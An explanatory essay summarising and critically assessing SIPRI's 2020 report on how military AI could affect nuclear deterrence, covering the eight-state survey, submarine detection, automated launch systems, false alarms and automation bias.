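# SIPRI's 2020 Report on Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk

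## The report and its survey of eight nuclear-armed states

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* is a report on how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect relations between nuclear-armed states and the chance of nuclear war. Vincent Boulanin, Lora Saalman, Petr Topychkanov, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson wrote it at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. SIPRI published it in June 2020 as the last product of a two-year project funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation.

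The report addressed four questions: what AI can do and what nuclear-armed states could gain from it; why and how much those states are investing in it, and whether they have planned a place for it in their nuclear forces; how military AI might change strategic stability and nuclear risk; and how governments could reduce the danger. Its main hypothesis was that AI's effects would differ by region, because regions differ in the size and sophistication of their arsenals, how fast their armed forces adopt technology, their geography, and how evenly matched the rivals are.

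Boulanin and colleagues drew on public documents about each state's AI and military programmes, earlier research, and four workshops that SIPRI held in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York. Scholars of nuclear weapons had turned to AI in growing numbers only since 2017, so there was little of this research, and the team found much of it abstract and centred on the West. The regional workshops, which brought together AI specialists, academics and practitioners in arms control and security, served partly to remedy this.

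Three volumes of essays by workshop participants preceded the final report. In the first, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (May 2019), Boulanin, Amadae, Avin and eleven other Euro-Atlantic experts explained the technology, reviewed Cold War automation and considered how AI might alter nuclear strategy. Saalman edited the East Asian volume (October 2019), which added studies of Chinese work on hypersonic weapons and of AI research in the two Koreas. Topychkanov edited the South Asian volume (April 2020), with chapters on India's reasons for bringing AI into its armed forces and on Pakistan's military uses of AI. A footnote in the final report wrongly dates the South Asian volume to April 2019.

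### Deterrence and the systems behind it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response the attacker would find unacceptable. The threat works only if the defender could still carry it out after absorbing a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union secured theirs by spreading warheads across bombers, land-based missiles and ballistic missile submarines, which are hard to find at sea. Because both sides could retaliate, neither could expect to gain by striking first.

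Strategic stability has many definitions, and the report uses a narrow one. Stability holds when no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear forces (arms race stability). A government that believes an adversary could destroy its weapons on the ground has a reason to fire early in a crisis and to build more weapons in peacetime, even if it is wrong.

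Deterrence also requires early warning and nuclear command and control. Early warning consists of the satellites, radars and software that detect an incoming attack. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which leaders direct nuclear forces and give launch orders. It is usually abbreviated as NC3 when communications are included. Leaders may have only minutes or as long as a few hours to identify a threat and choose a response. Under a "launch-on-warning" posture, they may order retaliation as soon as sensors detect the enemy's missiles. Boulanin and colleagues counted all of these systems, along with warheads and delivery vehicles, as nuclear weapon systems. They also examined non-nuclear weapons that could threaten a nuclear force, such as long-range precision missiles.

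### Machine learning, autonomy and the narrow-AI assumption

AI is an umbrella term for computing techniques that solve problems that once required human cognition. The report focuses on two areas of AI, machine learning and autonomy, because both advanced quickly during the 2010s.

Machine learning means building software that finds statistical patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. To build a program that recognises missile launchers in satellite images, for example, engineers collect a very large number of images, label the ones that contain a launcher, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The program can then sort new images. The method suits image recognition, anomaly detection and prediction wherever data are plentiful. However, a program trained on unrepresentative examples may fail on new ones. Engineers can see the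 program's inputs and outputs but struggle to trace the steps between them, so they may not foresee the failure. Examples are extremely scarce for early warning, because nobody has a collection of recordings of real nuclear missile attacks.

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input once someone has activated it. Experts measure its degree by how far a human operator stays involved, how well the machine copes with uncertainty, or which functions it performs alone. Machine learning can make a system more autonomous, but autonomy does not require it. For example, an intercontinental missile steers itself to its target after launch using automation that long predates recent advances in machine learning.

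The SIPRI study covers only narrow AI, meaning software for particular tasks that works reliably only in the conditions its makers intended. It excludes artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed the human ability to make sense of the world. According to the report, even the most optimistic researchers expected such AI to stay in "the realm of science fiction" for the foreseeable future. The support for this claim was thin even in 2020, as its footnote cites a 2017 article about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that a technological "singularity" would arrive by 2045.

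The assumption that each AI program performs one task no longer holds. In late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, analyse documents and images, and work for long stretches as an agent that operates other programs. Such models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. People can still dispute whether this amounts to general intelligence in the report's sense. The survey covers AI in particular radars, missiles and drones, so its tables would not include a staff officer's use of a general-purpose model to summarise intelligence or draft options for nuclear planning.

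### How the survey works

The survey, which is the report's longest chapter, covers the eight countries that openly declare their nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan and North Korea. For each country, it first describes the government's vision and policies on AI, then its capacity to adopt the technology and how its armed forces were already using it.

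A table for each state sorts examples into four categories: early warning and intelligence gathering, command and control, precision strike and delivery, and other examples, including cyber operations and physical security. The tables mark AI use in each example as "yes" or "no or unclear", and give most examples a status of research and development, production or deployment.

A "yes" in the tables often refers to a research project, so it does not necessarily mean that the state has deployed AI. "No or unclear" covers both evidence that a state does not use AI and a lack of evidence. The title of each table refers to the state's "nuclear deterrence architecture", but many of the rows concern conventional equipment with no established nuclear role.

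### The United States, Russia and China

The table below lists selected entries for the three states, with the status Boulanin and colleagues recorded in 2020. "Development" refers to their research and development category.

| Area | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning and intelligence | Project Maven, video analysis (development); Orca underwater drone (production) | National Defence Operations Centre, data handling (deployed); Kasatka, target detection (deployed) | Over-the-horizon radar (development) |
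| Command and control | Deep Green, decision support (development); stockpile management (development) | Perimetr, reserve launch system (deployed) | Joint command system drawing on a study of Deep Green (production) |
| Strike, delivery and missile defence | Aegis missile defence (deployed); three hypersonic weapons (development, AI use unclear) | Guidance for hypersonic cruise missiles (deployed); Poseidon underwater drone and Burevestnik cruise missile (development) | DF-ZF hypersonic glide vehicle (production); HSU-001 underwater drone (development) |
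| Other | Contest in automated cyber-defence (development); Sea Hunter submarine-tracking vessel (development) | Nerekhta armed ground robot (deployed) | Cyber operations and physical security (development) |

Boulanin and colleagues judged the United States the most advanced of the eight in adopting military AI, and among the most open about it. From 2014 its Department of Defense presented AI as a key to future military superiority, and in 2018 the department's advanced research agency, DARPA, announced a $2 billion AI programme. But the target-recognition systems in service could identify only large military objects of types that their makers had defined in advance, and most supposedly autonomous vehicles followed a list of coordinates that an operator had entered. These systems used traditional, hand-coded AI rather than recent advances in machine learning.

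There was almost no public information about AI in American nuclear forces. The government expected to spend about $494 billion on modernising and operating its arsenal between 2019 and 2028, and it planned to replace or upgrade every delivery system. Yet its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of nuclear policy, touched on AI only in a brief reference to a Russian underwater drone. According to the report, machine learning would probably improve guidance, early warning and maintenance. This assessment relied on an expert's essay in the Euro-Atlantic volume because no government plan was available.

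The number of systems listed as deployed is a poor guide to capability because it depends on what each government or manufacturer chooses to call AI. Five of the eight examples in Russia's table count as deployed, against one of thirteen for the United States and none of eleven for China, yet the report judged that Russia had difficulty competing at the level of the other two. When a Russian general presented an upgraded Tu-22M3M bomber in 2018, he announced that it had artificial intelligence, but SIPRI could not establish whether it did, or for what purpose.

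Perimetr is the entry most likely to mislead. The Russian table lists it as AI for the automated launch of a nuclear strike, but elsewhere the report describes a more limited system. The Soviet Union deployed Perimetr, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, in 1985 to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. If someone had switched the system on, a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and the link to the General Staff had been lost, Perimetr would have passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. By that account, a person still made the decision, and the system followed if–then rules without machine learning. Russian press reports described a later upgrade, but the authors could not tell whether it included AI.

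Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear weapon, is a better example of autonomy in nuclear delivery. It has a reported range of 10,000 kilometres and has to operate autonomously because nobody can steer a vehicle remotely over long distances in deep water. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia's national AI strategy of October 2019 dealt only with civilian uses. The head of Sberbank, a bank that helped draft the strategy, put the number of AI researchers in the country at no more than 6,500 in 2017.

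China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 is part of a wider policy of "military–civil fusion", under which the armed forces draw on the work of companies and universities. The plan's military priorities include intelligent weapons, intelligence analysis and cyber operations, but the government has not explained in official documents how these fit into its nuclear strategy.

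The report draws on Chinese technical writing, including a body of 400 articles, papers and books that was still under study. Some of this writing expresses concern that China's early-warning systems might fail to anticipate an incoming attack, which the researchers saw as a possible motive for putting more automation into command and control. Engineers' papers are useful evidence of what specialists are working on, but unlike a government plan, they may describe work that the leadership never approves. The researchers expected the DF-ZF, a manoeuvring vehicle for nuclear or conventional warheads, to rely on AI for guidance, but they marked AI use as unclear for most of the Chinese missiles and aircraft in the report's table.

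All these entries describe early 2020. Many concern prototypes or programmes that were still in development, so they provide a baseline but do not describe the forces of 2026.

### The other five states

The British Ministry of Defence had a fairly mature account of AI in warfare, centred on teams of humans and machines, but no public document connected it with the nuclear force. The British table includes the air-launched Brimstone missile, although Britain's nuclear deterrent is entirely sea-based. It also lists the commercial security program Darktrace as deployed, although according to a footnote it is not publicly known whether the armed forces use it.

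France planned to spend €100 million a year on military AI from 2019 to 2025 and adopted a military AI strategy in September 2019. Its official documents did not explicitly link AI to nuclear weapons. The authors expected France to be cautious, based on ministers' remarks about human command and the immaturity of the technology.

India set up separate civilian and military task forces on AI, and its defence ministry did not release the military group's full report. The SIPRI report concluded that AI was not yet crucial to Indian nuclear weapon systems but that its role would probably grow.

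The report describes Pakistan as the least able of the eight states to use recent AI for nuclear purposes. Pakistan spent about $3.3 million on AI in 2018. The table lists some of its cruise missiles as using AI because they navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored contour map, a long-established technique.

North Korea published almost nothing official. University papers pointed to early work on speech recognition, robotics and computer intrusion detection. The authors considered cyber operations the most likely military use and found no public evidence of machine learning in the country's nuclear forces.

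### What the survey found

Boulanin and colleagues concluded that all eight states had made AI a priority, but hardly any had explained how they would use it in their nuclear forces. In SIPRI's press release for the report, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Boulanin added that any answer to how and when they would do so was still speculative.

The report documents the silence on nuclear forces well for each state, but its claim about priorities is less well supported. According to the chapter, the United Kingdom had not yet made AI a central part of its military modernisation. Pakistan's armed forces had issued no AI strategy, and the presidential initiative that set out the country's ambitions emphasised civilian uses, especially education. The evidence for North Korea is Kim Jong Un's general praise for science and an expansion of university courses.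 It is safer to conclude that every government was promoting AI or related science in some form, often mainly for economic growth, and that most also wanted military benefits.

Public documents also cannot establish what a state is doing in secret. The report warned that governments withhold technical details and may exaggerate some advances and play down others. Differences in openness distort the comparison. The table for the United States is full of named research projects because the country publishes them, whereas a blank cell for North Korea could reflect secrecy or a lack of capacity. Israel is missing because the report covered only declared nuclear-armed states, and Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

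Software makes the problem worse because a satellite can photograph a new missile silo but not the program that sorts radar data. A government can also replace that program without changing anything an outsider could see.

### A "capability race"

Boulanin and colleagues preferred the term "capability race" for the competition between the major powers over AI, which journalists and scholars often call an arms race. Cold War arms races were about having more weapons, or faster and more accurate ones. AI is not itself a weapon, and the report compares it to electricity, which makes many different machines more useful. In 2020, states were competing for the skilled people, large sets of good data and computing power needed to build it. Private companies serving the consumer market led the field, with China a notable exception because of the state's hold over its firms. Private companies still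 produce the strongest public models in 2026.

The report's second reason was that constant talk of an arms race could help to cause one. Officials who keep hearing it may come to treat AI as a matter of national security, divide research along national lines and militarise it further.

The argument is persuasive as a description of 2020, though the report says only that the competition did "not (yet)" seem to be about acquiring large numbers of AI-powered weapons. Calling the competition a capability race should not suggest that it is less dangerous. Under the report's definition, strategic stability fails when a state has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces, and fear of a rival's progress in AI could create that incentive. A capability race in AI could therefore set off an arms race in warheads and missiles.

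## How AI could strengthen or weaken nuclear deterrence

Boulanin and colleagues could not learn from public documents how AI was changing nuclear forces, so they reasoned about how it might. Drawing on earlier research and their four workshops, they asked which uses of AI would make a state more confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and which would make its rivals less confident that they could.

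Experts can work out how a new sensor might lead a frightened government to build more warheads, and they can rule out some possibilities on physical or engineering grounds. But they cannot establish by reasoning alone how likely a chain of events is, or whether the good effects outweigh the bad. The researchers summarised the workshops with phrases such as "experts seem to agree", without counting how many people held each view. They called their destabilising scenarios speculative and expected the latest advances to take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities.

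### Uses that could steady deterrence

AI's most direct benefit would be better early warning. A surveillance drone with image-recognition software could detect unusual movements of troops or launchers on its own. Other software could search combined satellite, radar and intelligence data for signs that a rival is preparing an attack. Leaders would have better information and possibly more time to use it. A government that trusts its warning system also has less reason to fire on a doubtful signal.

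AI could also protect and maintain nuclear weapons. Machine learning can detect previously unknown malicious software and predict which parts are likely to fail. Russia has already sent anti-sabotage robots out with its mobile Yars intercontinental missiles. New delivery systems, such as hypersonic weapons and unmanned submarines, could make retaliation harder to prevent.

AI has also been proposed for crisis simulation, in which officials rehearse decisions in an interactive war game. The report's example is SIGNAL, an online game from the University of California, Berkeley, that tracks how players behave when they have different weapons, including precise low-yield nuclear ones. This example is weak evidence that AI helps, because the report describes what researchers hoped to learn from human players but does not explain what AI added.

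Inspectors could use AI to check whether states are keeping to arms control treaties. Image-recognition software could search satellite pictures for nuclear activity, allowing many more groups to do work that once only technologically advanced states could do. The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests was working on machine learning for its monitoring network, which includes seismic sensors.

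Nobody has settled which examples engineers should use to train such software, or whether public data are reliable enough. A state under inspection could also plant misleading data. Even with good data, engineers have no reliable mathematical method for verifying deep neural networks, the layered programs behind most of the recent work in machine learning. An accused government could dismiss a finding that nobody can explain. AI therefore looks more useful for helping inspectors decide where to look than for proving a violation.

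Several of these benefits put a rival at a disadvantage. A drone that gives one state better warning can also locate another state's missile launchers. In what scholars call a security dilemma, a step that makes one state feel safer makes its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds. Boulanin and colleagues identified four uses of AI that could set off such a response.

### The search for submarines

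Ballistic missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy because they can hide in a vast ocean that sensors penetrate poorly. Some scholars fear that AI will end this protection. Autonomous vehicles on and below the surface might be cheap enough to deploy in huge numbers to detect, follow and perhaps attack submarines. A government that believed a rival was tracking all its submarines could no longer count on them for retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, extended this argument to warheads and land-based missiles. They expected nuclear powers to move towards hair-trigger alert as disarming strikes became more feasible.

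The SIPRI report countered that naval warfare experts regarded the submarine scenario with "extreme scepticism". Seawater muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need, and a vehicle's sensors can find a submarine only if the vehicle is in the right place. The report took this judgement from a single 2016 journal article, but later research has given it much firmer support.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why searching for submarines is so slow. A hunter that can sweep an area once in time T, and detects any submarine it passes, will find a stationary submarine by time T. A moving submarine can slip into water the hunter has already covered, so under the standard formula for random search, the chance of detecting it by time t is 1 − e^(−t/T). That chance reaches 95% after about 3T and 99% after about 4.6T, but never 100%.

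Real sensors also raise false alarms. Software that processes sound from a noisy ocean may check for a submarine thousands or millions of times an hour. If it ran a million checks an hour and raised a false alarm in one of every 10,000, the crew would have to investigate 100 false contacts an hour. Engineers can make the software less sensitive, but it will then miss more quiet submarines. Better tracking software can handle some errors, but it cannot remove the ocean's noise.

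Drones would also struggle to follow a submarine once they had found it. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but no reliable distance. To work out the distance, a drone must be far more agile than its target or share readings with other drones, and those transmissions could reveal its position. Most drones lack a submarine's endurance.

Stefanick concluded that new technology would probably do more to protect these submarines than to help find them. China and Russia operate theirs largely in defended waters near home, where they can install seabed sensors, collect data and deploy decoys more easily than a distant enemy can. Hunters also risk being detected themselves. For example, if the defender's sensors find hunters at three times the rate at which hunters find submarines, the defender will make the first detection three times out of four.

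Submarines have not always been safe, however. During the Cold War, American attack submarines could follow the noisier Soviet boats, and a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that the navy knew exactly where they were. Since then Russian submarines have become much quieter, and the number of American attack submarines fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and reached a conclusion similar to Stefanick's. Only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez considered a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

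A Chinese study of August 2025 appears to show the opposite. Engineers led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute described an AI system that combines readings from sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with data on water temperature and salinity. *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* (Chen, 2025) reported that only one submarine in 20 would escape. But DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) noted that this figure came from computer simulations. It quoted Paul Schmitt, a naval warfare specialist, who thought AI could help hunters but called a fully networked system optimistic. Helicopters search a limited area, so the result applies more to pursuing a submarine near a known position than to searching the open ocean.

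For the next two decades, the evidence favours sceptics who doubt that submarines will become easy to detect, but forecasts for the middle of the century are less settled. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study that looks ahead to the 2050s, warns in its subtitle that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". But *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming seas would shorten sonar ranges in most of the areas it studied.

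Chokepoints, the narrow waters that a submarine must cross to reach its patrol area, are a more realistic worry. Autonomous vehicles could watch these passages and alert other forces, which would avoid a long random search. The main route from China's northern seas to the Philippine Sea is the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide. Chinese researchers have studied how well American and Japanese sensors there could hear a submarine. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wrote that commercially available sensors are now common around chokepoints, though new sonar alone will not make the oceans transparent. Chinese submarines can avoid the strait by staying in defended waters, so the main effect of sensors there may be to confine the submarines rather than expose them.

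Boulanin and colleagues expected better submarine detection to worry China, France, India and the United Kingdom most, because they have few missile submarines. As an illustration that is not from their report, suppose an enemy has a 0.3 probability of detecting each submarine at sea, independently of the others. A single submarine would then have a 0.7 probability of escaping detection. With four at sea, the probability that at least one escapes would be 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 0.992.

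The number of submarines at sea matters more than the number a state owns, since some will be in port or under repair. The example probably overstates the safety of larger fleets, because a sensor that can find one submarine may well find others of the same design. If the enemy always found either all four or none, the probability that at least one stays hidden would fall back to 0.7.

### Strikes on nuclear forces, better defences and nuclear drones

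AI could also help a state attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Machine learning could help missiles get past air defences, and autonomy could improve stealthy drones and hypersonic vehicles. Entanglement, the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces, increases the danger. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a later SIPRI paper (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), gave two examples. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system launches missiles with either type of warhead. A strike on such equipment during a conventional war could look like the start of an attempt to destroy the victim's nuclear forces.

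During its war with Russia, Ukraine used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, about five years after Boulanin and colleagues suggested that such capabilities could be decades away. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could prompt it to use nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer linked the change to Russian concern about drone attacks, although some of Ukraine's strikes came after the revision. The case supports the claim that conventional military uses of AI can affect nuclear policy, but it does not show that they lead to nuclear use, since Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons.

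Cyberattacks could threaten nuclear forces without a missile strike. American officials use the term "left of launch" for ways of defeating a missile before it takes off, which can include hacking the systems that control it. Machine learning can help attackers find unknown software flaws and help defenders detect intrusions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same argument and warns of new threats to command and control.

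AI has become much better at attacking ordinary computer networks since 2020, but public evidence does not show how well it would do against nuclear command systems, which are secret and have often used old equipment. The US armed forces used eight-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations until about 2019. Modern replacements may work better but could introduce new vulnerabilities.

Stronger defences can be destabilising too. Machine learning could help air and missile defences recognise and track targets, including types with so few real recordings that engineers must generate artificial ones. A rival that doubted its conventional forces could get through might then consider low-yield nuclear weapons instead. Missile defence also directly threatens a state's ability to retaliate, because a state that has lost most of its missiles in a first strike needs the remaining few to reach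 their targets. The report linked Russian and Chinese work on underwater drones and hypersonic gliders to American missile defence and the American programme for rapid long-range conventional strikes.

The remaining concern is that autonomous vehicles could deliver nuclear weapons. Experts from Europe and North America thought Western governments would not seriously consider arming fully autonomous vehicles with them. Russia's position was less clear, because its officials spoke of keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons while the country was developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Poseidon reportedly travels at 56 knots and dives to 1,000 metres, and Russia has built a large submarine, the *Belgorod*, to launch it.

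Poseidon shows how hard it is to classify these systems as stabilising or destabilising. It travels underwater, beyond the reach of missile defences, so it could reassure Russia that it would still be able to retaliate, which would reduce the pressure to strike first. But a malfunction or hack could lead to a nuclear explosion that nobody had ordered. Boulanin and colleagues observed that drones give leaders more time to decide because, unlike missiles, they can be recalled. This advantage may not apply to Poseidon, which has to operate without remote control.

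### Fear of a rival's progress

A state may react before a rival deploys any of these systems. Deterrence depends on what governments believe about each other, and a rival's AI is unusually easy to misjudge because outsiders cannot see the software and the same program may have civilian and military uses. Submarines and missiles also take many years to build, so planners who order them must guess what a rival will be able to do far in the future. A cautious government may prepare for the worst case.

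China's progress in submarine detection is hard to judge. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) called his conclusions about China's underwater drones and its "Transparent Oceans" initiative tentative because there was so little public information. A state might also exaggerate its progress on purpose, and DW suggested that the Chinese detection study might be an example. An exaggeration that frightened a rival into building more warheads would do harm even if the technology never worked.

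Boulanin and colleagues described five ways in which an insecure nuclear-armed state might respond:

- **Race to develop AI.** A state that fears falling behind may lower its safety standards and deploy unreliable systems.
- **Build more or better nuclear weapons.** After the United States announced in 2014 that it would use advanced technology to maintain its military lead, some analysts concluded that Russia would compensate with nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer thought that fear of increasingly autonomous American conventional forces was probably one cause of China's nuclear build-up.
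- **Change its nuclear doctrine.** Workshop participants discussed whether China or India might abandon their pledges not to use nuclear weapons first.
- **Raise its alert level.** In 2020 only Russia and the United States kept weapons ready to launch within minutes. If other states did the same, leaders would have less time to decide in a crisis. Some participants doubted that AI alone would cause this unless relations were already deteriorating badly.
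- **Automate the launch of its weapons.** A state that fears a sudden attack on its leaders could arrange for retaliation without them.

The main precedent for automation is the Soviet Perimetr system, which would have passed launch authority to officers in a bunker if a nuclear attack had cut off the General Staff. If the link still worked, the system would have done nothing, on the assumption that the leaders were alive.

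Perimetr could have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a Soviet leader who trusted it did not have to fire at the first warning to ensure retaliation. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret until the end of the Cold War, so it could do little to deter the United States. American officials decided against an equivalent because they feared a malfunction.

Some experts have since argued for a modern version. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises their argument that hypersonic weapons and underwater drones leave less time to respond, and that an automated system could retaliate even if an attack destroyed the country's command network. Recent survey experiments cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control, but this also makes a mistake harder to stop. Participants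 in the SIPRI workshops thought full automation was morally wrong and unlikely among the major powers, but did not rule it out for an insecure state such as North Korea.

### Unequal and equal rivals

The report concluded that AI's effect would depend on how evenly matched the rivals are. If one side is much stronger, AI could widen the gap and threaten the weaker side's ability to retaliate. Between roughly equal rivals, it might make each side more confident in its defences and more willing to accept that neither can win a nuclear war.

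The argument about unequal rivals is fairly strong. A state with few submarines or launchers has less room for losses, as the calculation above shows. Chernavskikh and Palayer also expected large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure while smaller ones became more vulnerable. But the outcome depends on who adopts the technology. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledged that a weaker state could make the relationship more stable by using AI to improve its own forces.

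The argument that equality between rivals steadies deterrence is weaker. If two states with identical arsenals both acquire sensors that can find all of each other's weapons, whichever strikes first could disarm the other. Each would therefore have a strong reason to attack early in a crisis. Equality helps only if both sides can still hide or protect enough weapons to retaliate.

The research on submarines suggests that they can at sea, but it does not settle the question for mobile missiles on land. Rivals are also rarely equal in every relevant way. Russia and the United States come closest in nuclear weapons, yet the report attributed Russia's interest in Poseidon to its weakness in conventional forces and missile defence. The balance between finding and hiding weapons is therefore a better guide to AI's effect than the relative strength of the two arsenals.

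## How AI could contribute to nuclear use: scenarios, past incidents and simulations

A government that doubts its ability to retaliate has a reason to fire early. Participants in workshops held by Boulanin and colleagues described three ways a crisis could then escalate to a nuclear launch. In accidental escalation, an unplanned action leads to nuclear use. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts intentionally, but its adversary interprets the action in a way nobody foresaw. In deliberate escalation, a government decides to use nuclear weapons.

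The participants gave no probabilities, so their scenarios show what could happen and which versions the experts found more believable, but not how likely each one is. North Korea appears repeatedly as the insecure state that might take risks with the technology, but none of the project's participants or authors came from there. They came from the other seven nuclear-armed states in the survey and from a dozen other places.

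### False alarms and the people who check them

Commanders adopt machine learning and autonomy to understand events sooner. When both sides do so, fighting speeds up and everyone has less time to decide. That gives armed forces a reason to automate warning and command further, which leaves people with less control if the software fails.

The workshops' main example was a modern version of a 1983 incident. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported five missiles coming from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was supervising the system, checked other intelligence with his team but could not establish whether the alarm was false. He reported it as false anyway, because he knew the system's technical weaknesses and doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. The alarm was false, as a satellite had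 misidentified what it detected. In the modern version, a warning system built with machine learning makes a similar mistake and leaders have minutes to respond.

American systems had produced two serious false alarms shortly before. On 9 November 1979, computers at three command posts showed a massive Soviet strike because a software simulation of an attack had somehow entered the live display. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip generated reports of an attack in which the number of missiles kept changing. Both times, officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars and found no attack. But the armed forces had already put all of North America's air-defence interceptors on alert in 1979, and missile and bomber crews in 1980. A rival that noticed these preparations could have mistaken them for the start of an attack.

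A person in the loop prevented disaster each time, but human supervision can fail too. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Some participants expected machine learning to make this bias worse, because operators may see less need to check a new system's warnings if it detects missiles better than the old one.

Operators can also trust a machine too little, and ignore or override correct information because of a mistaken assumption. The report gives the example of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which used its Aegis combat system to shoot down a commercial airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, on 3 July 1988, killing everyone on board. In other cases, an operator who has been watching an automated system cannot understand the situation quickly enough when an emergency begins. Boulanin and colleagues attributed to this problem two incidents during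 the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which American Patriot air-defence batteries hit friendly forces.

Training operators to doubt the machine would guard against automation bias, but it could also encourage the kind of error made aboard the *Vincennes*. Petrov correctly overrode his system, partly because he understood its faults. Operators may find a machine-learning system much harder to judge, because even its engineers struggle to trace how it reaches an answer.

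A Russian participant thought the danger was exaggerated. "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time", he argued, and states with weapons on alert have learned to require confirmation from several systems before launching. With machine learning, they would probably use different algorithms and training data in each system. The American incidents support his argument, because checking the raw data resolved both. The 1983 incident is less reassuring, because cross-checking left Petrov's team undecided.

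A second system adds more protection if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose, in an example that is not from the report, that two detectors each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 readings. If their errors are independent, both will err on the same reading once in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), or about once every two years at one reading a minute. If engineers instead trained both detectors on the same simulated attacks, and each errs half the time when the other does, they will err together once in 2,000 readings (1/1,000 × 1/2), or about every 33 hours.

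Shared training data is a realistic worry, because real examples are scarce and engineers may have to rely on similar simulations. Combining different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, would help more than running two programs on the same data. A hacker who deceived both systems at once would also invalidate the calculation.

Other participants, again citing North Korea, replied that some states would lack the money or the will for such precautions. They thought a false alarm of this kind was unlikely to lead India or Pakistan to launch outside a deep crisis or war, because neither country reportedly had early-warning systems or operationally deployed nuclear weapons. They also worried that, as warning systems grow more complex, operators may struggle to tell a malfunction from a cyberattack. A government that mistook a malfunction for sabotage could conclude that an attack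 had begun.

### Misreading an unmanned vehicle

Ambiguity can cause inadvertent escalation even when nothing malfunctions. A drone that flies itself looks much like one with a remote pilot, and a radar operator may be unable to tell whether an approaching drone carries cameras or weapons. States may also send unmanned vehicles to places where they would hesitate to risk a crew. Participants considered two mistakes: a state might take a surveillance vehicle for an armed one, or suspect that a conventionally armed vehicle was carrying a nuclear weapon. They did not think either mistake would be enough to cause nuclear use in the near term, but they rated the danger differently by region.

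India and Pakistan were only beginning to adopt armed drones. After a suicide attack killed 40 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in February 2019, each country carried out airstrikes on the other's territory, but they kept the conventional clash limited and reportedly did not change the alert status of their nuclear weapons. A Pakistani participant thought Pakistan would be more likely than India to escalate inadvertently in a severe crisis, because it has weaker conventional forces and has signalled that it might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

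The point about drones is out of date, since both countries used them against each other in their May 2025 conflict. That conflict ended without nuclear use, which supports the point about restraint.

In assessing China's relations with India and the United States, participants relied mainly on the Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges. They thought a Chinese drone would be unlikely to look like a nuclear attack, and that China would probably hold back if it detected an American drone. A Chinese expert was more concerned about cyberattacks. An American participant expected unmanned vehicles to lead to more small confrontations short of war, because losing one is much less serious for a government than losing a crew. When China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016, it returned the vehicle within about a week, and relations did not get much worse.

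This reasoning holds only if China and India keep their pledges in a crisis and their rivals believe them.

The relationship between Russia and the West seemed more dangerous. Russia and the United States had nuclear weapons on high alert, both were developing unmanned vehicles that could carry them, and their relations were at their worst since the Cold War. Participants thought a misunderstanding was most likely underwater, where sensors identify objects poorly and crews cannot easily signal their intentions.

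One participant imagined Russian sensors near Murmansk, a major naval base, detecting an unknown object that could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. The United States detects the change and does the same. The object is a surveillance vehicle belonging to a non-nuclear American ally, which has lost control of it and told nobody. The report calls this a remote possibility. AI plays a small part, because a prompt warning from the ally could stop the escalation.

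### Deepfakes

A third party could also create ambiguity on purpose. The report focuses on deepfakes, which are convincing but false images, recordings or videos made with generative adversarial networks. In this method, one program produces fakes while another tries to detect them, and both improve as they compete.

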